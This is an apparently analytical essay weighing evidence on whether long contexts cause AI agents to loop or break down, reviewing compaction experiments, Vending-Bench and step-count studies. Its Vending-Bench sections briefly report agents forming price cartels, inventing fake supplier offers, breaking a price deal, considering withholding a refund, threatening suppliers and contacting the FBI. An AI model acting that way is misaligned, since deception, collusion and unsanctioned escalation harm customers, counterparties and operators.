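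This differs from what Cognition saw, because the limit was real, the warning was accurate, and Opus 5.5 did not misjudge how much context it had left. But it seldom used the tool that would have given it more. It may behave differently in a harness that compacts the context without warning, like the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.5.

Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" for another behavior, summarizing long before it is necessary. Their prompt normally told models to wait until the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 typically made its first summary when the context was 16% full, and Kimi K3 when it was 29% full. Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower at limits of 128,000 tokens and above than they did with automatic compaction. Opus showed no comparable loss.

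An agent can summarize early without misjudging its context limit. Kimi K3's training penalized overly long runs, which may have taught it to save tokens even when it had plenty. An agent that summarizes at 16% of a 128,000-token limit has only about 20,000 tokens in its context. If it then starts repeating itself, the missing history is a more likely cause than the length of the remaining context.

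## Context compaction and loops

If long contexts cause loops, shortening the context should reduce them. Harnesses routinely shorten contexts, so researchers can test this prediction without building anything new. In most tests so far, agents looped more after the harness shortened their history. These results don't clearly show how length affects looping, because shortening a history also changes what it contains.

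### Three ways to shorten a history

Truncation is the simplest method. The harness drops the oldest turns until the rest fits, but keeps the system prompt and the user's request. The agent then has an exact record of recent events and no record of anything earlier.

Masking removes old tool results but keeps the calls that produced them. An agent with a masked history can see that it opened a file, but not what the file contained. LOCA-bench tested a form of masking, which raised success rates by less than three points. None of the studies below measured how masking affects loops.

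Compaction replaces old events with a summary that a model writes. In the harness that Chen and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. The agent's history passes a set threshold, such as 4,096 tokens.
2. The harness keeps the system prompt, the task and the six most recent messages.
3. The agent's own model summarizes everything in between, with instructions to preserve exact values, results and completed actions.
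4. The agent continues from the shortened context until it passes the threshold again.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompts of two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. OpenClaw prompts the model to summarize the user's goal, the work done so far, any obstacles, the main decisions, the next steps and any data the agent will need. At the next compaction, the model updates this summary without seeing the original events again, so an omission can last for the rest of the run. Hermes Agent puts an instruction before each summary to treat it as background and avoid repeating the work it describes, evidently because its developers expected agents to redo finished work.

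### More loops with less text

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got row 3, column 0. It later repeated the search twice and got the same answer, because it had never marked that server as visited. The second and third searches count as loops under their exact-match definition.

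They gave the small model Qwen3-8B 300 tasks, with up to 30 turns for each:

| History available to the agent | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Summarized at 4,096 tokens | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| Summarized at 2,048 tokens | 64.7 | 20.0 |
| Truncated at 4,096 tokens | 65.3 | 18.0 |

A looser threshold of 8,192 tokens gave a loop rate of 51.0%, so the rate rose steadily as the context shrank. Runs with summaries had more chances to loop because they were longer, averaging 15.0 steps instead of 12.2, but length can't explain the result, because the share of actions that were exact repeats also rose, from 6.6% to 24.8%. The result does depend on how repetition is defined, since calls that closely resembled an earlier one without being identical fell from 46.7% of actions to 34.3%.

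Summaries also increased looping in Qwen3-14B, from 33.3% to 42.9% of runs, and in Qwen3-32B, from 26.0% to 38.5%. They made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which looped in about 44% of runs either way.

For Google's Gemini models, Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 1,400 tokens, because these models finished their tasks in less text. They report that compaction made Gemini 3.1 Pro loop 2.9 times as often, but this figure compares all the full-history runs with only those summarized runs that were long enough to trigger compaction. Long runs loop more anyway. The increase is smaller when both versions are limited to the same tasks:

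| Model | Tasks compared | Loops with full history (%) | Loops with summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 191 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 226 | 46.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 139 | 33.1 | 61.9 |

Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so the difference of about twelve tasks for Flash-Lite could be due to chance. The other two differences are too large to be explained that way.

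All of these loops arose in very short contexts. A threshold of 4,096 tokens leaves the agent with roughly 3,000 words of history, and even a Qwen3-8B run with the full history came to about 24,000 tokens. Loops therefore don't require a long context, although a long context could still make them more likely.

The timing of the repeats is also awkward for the length explanation. With the full history, 2.3% of the first five steps were repeats, compared with 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Context length could explain this rise, since the context grows with every step. But when summaries kept the context short, the share rose much more steeply, from 4.1% to 42.8%. (Chen and colleagues call this share the loop hazard, but it includes every repeat within a loop, so it isn't the chance that a loop begins.)

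### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with a loop failed more often in all six models that Chen and colleagues compared. These figures come from runs with summaries:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop (%) | Failure rate without a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4 | 12.8 |
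| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 11.7 |

Hard tasks could produce both loops and failures, so the table doesn't show that loops cause failure. Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, provides a better test. They collected cases in which an agent repeated an action and later broke out of the loop, then trained the model to prefer the later action to the repeat. This cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% but raised its success rate only from 25.1% to 25.9%. It probably looped mostly because it couldn't solve the tasks. The larger Qwen models' success rates rose by about seven points, so loops may have caused some of their failures. The training also made agents finish much sooner, which could have affected success in other ways.

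The trained model looped in less than 13% of runs in every setting, from the full history to the shortest summaries. A model's learned habits contribute a great deal to looping, in addition to whatever the context contributes.

### Deleting the record of one action

To find out why compaction increases loops, Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent repeats an action when it no longer has a record of it. They chose 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, across 253 tasks, where the harness had already compacted the history and the agent was about to act. For each point they prepared two versions of the context, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result, and one without them. They sampled the agent's next action eight times from each version.

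The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. The increase is unsurprising, since Gumaan also saw repeats rise after deleting failed calls from a smaller model's history.

Deleting the record also made the context slightly shorter. A second experiment removed this difference by keeping all versions the same length. It used 150 points at which the agent had actually looped, and 16 samples for each version:

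| What the context contained | Repeated the action (%) |
|---|---|
| The original call and result | 15.3 |
| One line stating the action and its result | 17.6 |
| The same line inside the summary | 16.5 |
| The result, without saying that the agent had run the call | 18.9 |
| No record | 43.3 |

Whether the record was present affected looping, while its wording and position made little difference. Since context length was constant, this is good evidence that lost information can cause loops independently of context length.

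Lost information can't explain all of these loops, though. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarized. When every earlier call stayed in context, 29.0% of runs looped. Most of the loops that compaction added therefore involved summarized calls.

The 25.2% rate is also a rough test of whether context length matters. If long contexts made agents overlook visible records, shrinking the context should have sharply reduced repeats of visible calls, but the rate fell by only four points. Some of those runs may have started looping because the agent repeated a call that had been summarized. That repeat would have put a new result in view, so a third attempt would count as repeating a visible call. Excluding any such runs would lower the rate, so length may still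 have had some effect.

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments gives the length explanation more support. Immediately after Qwen3-8B first ran an action, it chose the same action again in 4.9% of samples. At the later point where it had looped in the original run, it did so in 16.5%, although the record of the action was still in its context. The record may lose influence as text accumulates after it. But the agent was already known to loop at these later points, and repeating a call often makes more sense after other actions have changed the situation.

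Better records did not help much in full runs. When the summary included a ledger of every action the agent had tried, Qwen3-8B looped in 62.7% of runs, slightly more than with the standard summary. This seems to conflict with the finding that one accurate line prevents most repeats. The ledgers may have contained mistakes because the model wrote them itself, and a long list of past actions may also give the agent something to copy.

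A direct warning also did little to stop the agent from proposing repeated calls. Chen and colleagues tested a harness that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed at least one repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

### Restarting agents from the same state

In their August 2026 study, Min and colleagues compared the same agent's next actions with and without a fresh summary. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps through code, and had MiniMax-M3 both act as the agent and write the summaries. At each of 590 compactions, they restored the apps to their state at that moment and let the agent continue for up to five actions, several times from the context from before the compaction and several times from the summary.

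Both sets of continuations followed the same number of steps and the same failures, so step count and earlier failures can't explain a difference between the two sets.

The agent did worse with the shorter context. When it worked from the summary, it made about 11 more errors and repeated about 3 more earlier calls per 100 continuations at the first action. The excess of repeated calls grew at the second action and remained through the fifth. That order makes sense if a missing or incorrect detail in the summary, such as a wrong variable name, first causes an error and the agent then goes back to recover the detail. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Min and colleagues counted a repeated call even if it returned a new result, so some of these repeats may have been useful.

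A related test suggests that the summaries weakened the effect of recent events. Min and colleagues measured how far the agent's choices moved from those it made with the full history, on a scale where 0 means identical choices. The difference was 0.149 when the latest events remained word for word, 0.233 when the summary absorbed them and 0.289 when the context left them out. Summarizing the events therefore preserved about 40% of their influence. The experiment doesn't show whether the summary omitted details, the summary distorted them or the agent used it poorly.

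Summaries also made agents less likely to stop. Min and colleagues took the last decision before an agent ended its task and sampled its choice ten times from each of three contexts. With a 2,000-token budget, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples from a summary, 66.6% from the full history and 77.2% from a truncated history. The truncated history was much shorter than the full one, so this is some evidence that a shorter context can help if it keeps the latest events intact.

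### Smaller windows and less reliable agents

In September, much the same team examined the longer-term effects of compaction in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They ran GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 three times on each of 90 AppWorld tasks, with progressively smaller limits on the context. As the limit shrank, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share it solved at least once, so most tasks remained possible but agents solved them less consistently. Agents also took more steps.

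A few bad summaries caused most of the serious harm. To see whether the harm built up gradually, the researchers tested 197 compactions one at a time. From the saved state at each compaction, they ran the agent to the end of the task nine times with the summary and nine times without it, with no further compaction. The summary lengthened the rest of the run in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. In 11 cases, it lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

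Summaries added steps less consistently in two other sets of tasks. They lengthened the run at 109 of 211 compactions in office tasks and at 95 of 200 in customer service tasks. Both are about half, roughly what chance would produce if summaries had no effect on length. The extra steps aren't necessarily loops, since the study did not report how many were repeated calls.

Min and colleagues then used the harmful cases to revise the instructions for writing summaries. These were GPT-5.6 Luna's results on 168 new AppWorld tasks:

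| History | Average success (%) | Solved in all three runs (%) | Average steps | Peak input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.1 | 78.6 | 12.1 | 12,530 |
| Truncated | 53.2 | 45.2 | 30.0 | 7,140 |
| Original summary prompt | 78.6 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 9,230 |
| Revised summary prompt | 84.7 | 79.8 | 16.6 | 9,030 |

The revised prompt restored success to the full-history level without using more context, so a summary's content matters as well as its length. Agents still took about four more steps than with the full history, which suggests they were still spending some effort recovering lost information.

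The August study found a larger difference with another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code. Its success rate was 46.1% with OpenClaw's summary prompt and 84.5% with a revised prompt at the same 4,096-token limit. With the full history, it was 82.7%. But the revised prompt also contains tips about AppWorld, such as which app stores the user's contacts, so part of the gain may come from these tips rather than from a better record of the run.

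### Checking the same answer hundreds of times

The most extreme repetition after compaction comes from agents that answer questions about business and research data. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks. Its compaction was unusually aggressive. After every step, the model rewrote a short memory containing its goal, the work done, the values it had computed and any open questions. This kept each prompt to about three times the size of the first one, compared with fourteen times for full transcripts.

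On DataClaw, a set of consulting questions about messy company data, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with compaction reached 100 or more model calls, compared with none of its runs without compaction. Rewriting the memory takes a separate call, so 100 calls are only about 50 actions, but GPT-5.5 normally needed seven or eight calls per question. In one case, it had to say which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. It recorded the answer by its ninth call, then spent about 300 more actions verifying it.

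The same form of compaction led to loops for two different reasons. In GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, 81% of repeated actions re-checked a value that was still in memory, possibly because the memory did not clearly record that the agent had already verified it. In the two weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, only 14% of repeated actions re-checked a stored value, and most of the rest fetched information that a rewrite had dropped from memory.

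Loops were more common on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 looped on 22% of tasks that required one to three steps and 70% of those with eleven or more. Compaction kept the prompts short throughout, so a growing context is unlikely to explain the increase. Longer tasks involve more intermediate values that the agent can lose or decide to recheck.

Compaction disrupted stronger models less. It changed little about how Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra worked overall, but the share of Astra's runs that contained an identical repeated action rose by 12 percentage points.

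Compaction did help the two weakest models on the longest third of tasks, as the length explanation would predict. It reduced how often they gave up on those tasks by six points, and its effect on their accuracy was 2.5 points better there than on their other tasks. But it lowered their accuracy by 1.2 points overall, so any accuracy gain on the long tasks must have been small. Part of the benefit may have come from avoiding overflow, since some of GLM-4.7-Flash's full transcripts did not fit in its short context window.

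Adding text to the prompt reduced looping. In some runs, Sourati and colleagues included a description of the available data in every prompt, separate from the memory, which roughly doubled the amount of input. Across all benchmarks, compaction increased the share of GPT-5.5's runs with at least 100 calls by 10.7 points without the description and by 1.6 points with it. If the number of tokens were the main cause of these loops, the longer prompts should have made them worse.

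### What compaction can and can't test

Compaction shortens the context, which may prevent loops, but it also removes or rewords information, which can cause them. An experiment that compares loop rates before and after compaction measures only the net effect, so these results don't show that length is harmless. Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose by 28 points with summaries. Lost information could have added 28 points while length had no effect, or it could equally have added 38 points while the shorter context took away 10.

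The full histories were also fairly short, averaging about 24,000 tokens in CodeGym and peaking at about 12,500 in AppWorld. Google noticed its Pokémon agent repeating itself well beyond 100,000 tokens. A 12,500-token history may not be long enough to impair an agent at all, in which case shortening it can only do harm. Sourati and colleagues also examined full-history prompts of more than 60,000 tokens, where compaction halved the number of tokens but still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. However, this result concerns wrong answers, not loops.

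The results are evidence that compaction is not a general cure for loops and that breakdowns can occur without a long context. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent with 200,000 tokens of intact history is more likely to loop than one with 20,000.

A fair test would keep the information the same and change only the amount of text around it. Researchers could save an agent's state partway through a task, as Min and colleagues did, so that every continuation starts with the same completed steps, failures and remaining work. They could then continue the run from a short context and a long one, each with and without the record of a recent action. The long context should contain everything in the short one, plus realistic but irrelevant tool output, because blank spaces and random tokens can themselves do harm. Placing the extra text before the record would test length alone,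 while placing it afterward would also test the record's distance from the agent's next action. The harness should not show how much context is left, since some models wrap up when it does.

If length causes loops, agents should repeat the action more often in a long context than in a short one, even when the record is there. Chen and colleagues measured repeat rates in short contexts and found 15.3% with the record and 43.3% without it. The experiment still needs the same measurement at 100,000 tokens or more.

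## Whether breakdowns begin when the context fills

Premise 4 is that breakdowns in real runs begin when the context is long. Testing it requires knowing when each breakdown began and how much text the model was reading then. No study reports both for a large set of agent runs, but three come close enough to be informative.

### How a vending business collapses

In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent found wholesalers through a search engine, ordered stock by email and set prices. A sub-agent standing in for a human worker filled the machine and collected the cash. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

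Each model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It could save older information in a scratchpad and two databases, but models did not always use these well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

Most collapses began when an agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. A supplier's confirmation email gives the date on which the order should arrive, but the goods may come later that day, after the agent has started its morning's work. The agent tells the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reports an error because the storeroom is empty. Waiting a day would solve the problem, but many agents treated the error as a crisis. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, threatening legal action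 with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

Some agents recovered after breaking down. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, had declared its business a failure by message 245 and later begged for something else to do. More than 800 messages after giving up, it rechecked the date on an old email, worked out that its goods had arrived, and resumed selling.

An agent can misread a delivery date with very little text in its context, and the most famous collapse, the run that ended with Sonnet reporting to the FBI, probably began that way. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 82% of the way through a run, so its runs lasted about 124 days. Its memory filled on day 51, which would be roughly message 800. In the FBI run, Sonnet was already searching for emergency contacts at message 190, when its memory was probably about a quarter full. This estimate relies on averages, and an agent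 that writes long emails fills its memory faster, but Sonnet would have had to fill its memory more than four times as fast as average for it to be full by then.

### The day sales stop and the day memory fills

Backlund and Petersson tested the role of length by comparing two dates for each model, averaged over its runs:

| Model | Days until sales stop | Days until memory is full | Difference |
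|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167. In their abstract, Backlund and Petersson take the lack of a clear correlation as a sign that the breakdowns don't come from memory limits, and in their conclusion they state that breakdowns are not directly related to the context filling up. They are more cautious where they report the correlation, saying only that growing input can't be the sole explanation.

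That low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.81, or to 0.84 if Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model whose memory filled earliest, is also removed. Gemini 2.0 Pro's figures may come from a single run, because its average and minimum are identical for both net worth and units sold. The other models' averages differ from their minimums, as expected from five runs. Even with all nine models included, the sample is so small that the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.56 and 0.75.

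So the table doesn't show that the two dates are unrelated. But a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns either, because both dates depend on how many messages a model uses per simulated day. Suppose memory always fills at message 800 and every agent breaks down at message 1,200 for an unrelated reason. A model that uses 10 messages a day would fill its memory on day 80 and break down on day 120. A model that uses 20 a day would do so on days 40 and 60. The two dates would be perfectly correlated even though neither event caused the other.

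A breakdown can also delay when memory fills, because an agent that has given up and only waits for the next day adds little text. This could explain why Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. The breakdown may therefore have caused the outlier that produces the low correlation.

The gap between the day a model's memory filled and the day it stopped selling is more informative than the correlation between the two. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory was full, and Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days. Once its memory was full, Sonnet's context stayed at about 30,000 tokens, so context growth can't have made it stop selling. Daily tool use in the four main models also fell noticeably after about day 120, long after their memory normally filled, although part of that decline may reflect runs that had already ended.

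A long context could still have posed a constant risk. If reading 30,000 tokens at every step carried a 1% chance of breakdown per day, half of the runs would still be going 69 days after the memory filled, so a 51-day gap would not be surprising. The table is evidence against the idea that breakdowns begin as the context fills, but it can't show whether breakdowns are more likely when the context stays long than when it stays short.

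Three Gemini models stopped selling within a week of filling their memory. Once the memory was full, the harness began discarding the oldest text, which may have included supplier addresses or the terms of an order. The agents may have failed because they lost this information. With so few models, the timing could also be a coincidence.

### Larger and smaller memories

Backlund and Petersson compared contexts of different lengths by running GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger memories did worse. All the agents used their notes and databases about equally often, so better note-taking doesn't explain why those with smaller memories did better.

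This is the paper's best evidence that longer contexts do harm, but it is weak and in some tension with the abstract. Each memory size had five runs, and in the standard 30,000-token version only two of the five ended with a higher net worth than they started with, so one more lucky run could change the ranking. The results are business scores, which fall when an agent sets poor prices as well as when it breaks down. Performance also declined over time in the agents with 10,000 tokens of memory, so a long context isn't necessary for a decline.

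A larger memory also retains more of the agent's old mistakes. An agent with a 60,000-token memory keeps reading its own alarmed emails long after they would have dropped out of a 10,000-token memory. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content.

GPT-4o mini got stuck for a reason unrelated to memory size. When the researchers removed the daily fee, it did not sell more. It appeared to fall into a loop of waiting for the next day, as if it no longer had a reason to act.

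Backlund and Petersson now attribute more to context length than their paper did. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview, they confirmed that the context in the first Vending-Bench stayed the same size once it was full. But Backlund recalled, as almost the main lesson, that very full context windows crashed the models. He added that labs were not yet training for long contexts then. One interviewer explained the FBI episode differently, noting that Sonnet kept trying to quit and kept seeing the $2 charge, perhaps thirty times, which might disturb a model at any context length.

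### Whether newer models still melt down

Vending-Bench 2 is a harder test of endurance than the original. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the scores, describes it as a year-long simulation in which some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, compared with at most 2,000 in the original.

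Meltdowns seem to have become rare. Backlund told Latent Space that models now survive the full year all the time, whereas earlier ones broke down sooner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

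In a 2026 conference talk, Petersson described other misconduct. Agents formed price cartels and invented lower offers from rival suppliers, and one considered withholding a refund on the grounds that a simulated customer could not be harmed. This behavior may be worse than a meltdown, but it requires a coherent agent.

If newer models stay coherent for two or three times as many messages, neither a high step count nor a context that stays full can be enough on its own to break an agent. But the harness also changed between the two versions, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. None of these accounts gives a meltdown rate, and an average over five runs can hide one that collapsed. Surviving the year shows only that the agent stayed solvent. Low scores don't reveal breakdowns either. Petersson said that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 because Anthropic had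 removed training in business skills.

### When tool use becomes disordered

Khanal and colleagues recorded breakdowns by step, a finer unit of time for an agent than days. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks, sorted into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which gave 23,392 completed runs.

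The Meltdown Onset Point is the first step that triggers the entropy alarm. In practice, this happens when an agent has used at least four different tools in its last five calls, after a period of less varied tool use.

A plain loop never sets off this alarm, but normal work could. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, writes a repair and runs the tests has used four tools in four calls, which could be enough to trigger it, so some of the recorded meltdowns may have been agents working competently.

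These are the rates and median onsets for the four models with the most alarms on longer tasks, in the simpler of the two harnesses:

| Time a person would need | DeepSeek V3 | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-4.5 Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 4%, step 11 | 4%, step 13 | 0% | 1% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 10%, step 14 | 7%, step 16 | 2%, step 16 | 4%, step 20 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 5%, step 18 | 4%, step 16 | 2%, step 11 | 2%, step 34 |
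| Over 120 minutes | 19%, step 17 | 13%, step 24 | 4%, step 15 | 0% |

The medians lie between steps 10 and 24, except for one of 34 in a group with a 2% rate. Khanal and colleagues associate meltdowns with tasks that fill the context window, but the limits they set on the harness suggest that the contexts were short.

The harness capped each reply at 2,048 tokens and each tool result at 4,000 characters, or about 1,000 tokens, so a step could add at most about 3,000 tokens. Not counting the initial prompt, the context could have reached about 30,000 tokens by step 10 and 73,000 by step 24. Few agents would have used the full allowance at every step.

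The harness also limited each run to 120,000 tokens of input, which suggests much smaller contexts if the limit covers the total over all calls, as model providers' billing does. In that case, an agent whose history grew evenly could have reached only about 24,000 tokens of context in a 10-step run. In a 24-step run it could have reached only about 10,000, because the same total had to cover more calls. The average cost of a run, about half a cent, is consistent with this reading, since it would buy about 36,000 input tokens across all calls at DeepSeek V3's price.

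Whatever the alarm detects usually began when the context held a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of tokens. This is evidence against premise 4 for disordered tool use. It provides little evidence about plain loops, because the alarm can't detect them and the harness often cut them short.

The early onsets don't show that early steps are the riskiest, because most runs ended before step 30 and so most alarms had to come before then. Software tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed about 15 to 25 tool calls, and comparable document tasks needed only 4 to 8. The token and step limits also cut off the long runs in which late breakdowns would appear. Estimating the risk at each step would require dividing the number of alarms at that step by the number of runs still going, and the median onsets don't provide those counts.

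*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a definition of breakdown tied more closely to the agent's work. It examined 914 failed attempts to repair software in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a faulty repair. In 29% of these attempts, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived. In another 11%, it wrote a repair close to the correct one and later overwrote or corrupted it. Five agents wrote a repair identical to the reference solution and then destroyed it.

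Repeated failed edits were more common in longer runs, but ruining good work was not. Kim and colleagues infer that an agent can ruin good work without any decline caused by a filling context window. The link between run length and repeated editing is harder to interpret. An agent needs several steps to make three failed edits, so longer runs would show this pattern more often even if every step carried the same risk.

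### Step count as the rival explanation

Mittal (2026) argues most directly against context length as the cause. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study of nine models and 10,664 runs, concludes that agents' performance declines because of the number of steps they take.

The comparison uses three artificial tasks. In one, the model keeps track of several account balances through a series of transactions. In another, it follows a variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractors. In the third, it applies a series of edits to a short piece of text. The number of operations ranged from 2 to 32, and Mittal presented the same problems in three ways:

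| Condition | How the operations arrived | Change in log-odds per doubling of operations | Change in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | −36% |
| Compressed | One per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over state | −0.69 | −50% |
| Padded | All in one turn | −0.40 | −33% |

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If a model succeeds 90% of the time with two operations, these slopes imply a success rate with 32 operations of about 61% in the natural condition and 36% in the compressed one.

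Shortening the history made the decline steeper, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. If the growing history were the cause, shortening it should have slowed the decline. Putting everything into one turn didn't detectably change the slope, although success was lower from the start. Mittal takes this to mean that spreading the work over many turns isn't the problem. On this account, the remaining explanation is that it is difficult to carry out many operations that depend on one another.

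The compressed condition is weaker evidence, because compression removed information as well as text. Mittal acknowledges that a model in this condition loses its own earlier reasoning. Agents that work from summaries also tend to loop more, for much the same reason. The harm from losing information could easily hide any benefit from shorter text.

The conclusion needs a comparison that makes the text longer while keeping the number of operations the same, and none of the three conditions provides one. Despite its name, the padded condition adds no irrelevant text. In both the natural and padded conditions, length rises with the number of operations, as it does in ordinary agent runs, so a problem with 32 operations has far more text than a problem with two.

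"Step count" here also means the amount of dependent work in a task. In the padded condition, the model receives all 32 operations at once, so it has taken no earlier actions, yet its success fell at nearly the same rate as in the natural condition. This decline is evidence about the effect of dependent work, but it doesn't show that an agent becomes less reliable because it has already acted many times.

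Mittal's fourth task is closer to real agent work. The agent has to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one, and it can't plan ahead because each link reveals only the next. DeepSeek-V3 solved every chain of two or four links but only 27% of those with 16, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to zero. However, Mittal applied the three conditions only to the other tasks, so we can't compare the effects of step count and length on the task with the most severe decline.

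### What the step-count study leaves open

The contexts in Mittal's study were probably short. A history of 32 brief instructions and replies might come to a few thousand tokens, far below the lengths where people usually worry about context rot. The steep declines are good evidence that agents can fail without a long context, but they don't show what a context of 200,000 tokens would add.

The study also measures success rather than loops or incoherence. A run counts as a failure whether the model repeats itself forever or stays coherent but reports a wrong total because of one incorrect balance. The closest measure to a breakdown is what Mittal calls format drift, when the harness can't read the model's reply as a valid action. This affected 21% of runs and became more common as the number of operations grew. Separate format drift figures for the three conditions would have been more relevant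 to agent breakdowns than the success rates.

Mittal also argues that the risk of error rises during a run, because accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But models rarely recovered from an error, and a wrong balance makes later balances wrong too, so accuracy could fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant. For example, if every step carried a 2% risk of a first error and all later answers were then wrong, accuracy over 30 steps would average about 90% in the first third and 60% in the last.

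More seriously, the study's projections are inconsistent with its own formula. According to Mittal, success follows a geometric law, in which a model that completes each step with probability *r* completes *H* steps with probability *r*^*H*. The study gives an average *r* of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 0.02. A rate of 0.42 at eight steps requires an *r* of about 0.90, and the projected rate of 0.24 at a hundred steps requires about 0.986, so no single value of *r* fits both.

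One possible explanation is that the projections average separate curves for different models and tasks, so a few combinations with almost perfect reliability keep the average high at long horizons while the rest fall to zero. But Mittal says the calculation uses the average reliability, which doesn't give these results. This mistake makes the projections for real agent work unusable as they stand, but it doesn't undermine the slopes in the three conditions, which come from a separate analysis.

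*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) appears to offer independent support for the step-count explanation. In this study, Llama 3.3 70B could sustain about 28 reasoning steps with its full context window of 128,000 tokens and 27 with the window capped at 8,000. This is good evidence that window size does not set the limit, but weaker evidence about the effect of text length, because a cap changes nothing unless the text exceeds it. Twenty-eight steps fit within 8,000 tokens if they average fewer than about 285 tokens each, so the model may have read almost the same text under every cap.

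### Evidence from much longer contexts

Most of the models in Mittal's study date from 2024, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and newer models may respond to length differently. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 by padding a set of visual puzzles with hundreds or thousands of unsolved practice problems. When the prompt grew from about 99,000 tokens to 791,000, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs.

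Length alone seems unlikely to cause sudden collapse in a model that handles long text this well. But the shorter prompt was already long, so the test would miss any harm that occurs before 99,000 tokens. The test also scored answers to puzzles, and a model might still answer those accurately but start to repeat itself during a long run of actions.

The clearest evidence that long contexts can produce degenerate output comes from research that didn't test agents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) measures how often models kept writing until they hit their output limit, which it treats as a sign of lost coherence. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 0.3% with 32,000 tokens of context to 37.0% with 200,000. Smaller models generally had higher rates, but the much larger GLM-4.6 still reached 11.6% at 200,000 tokens.

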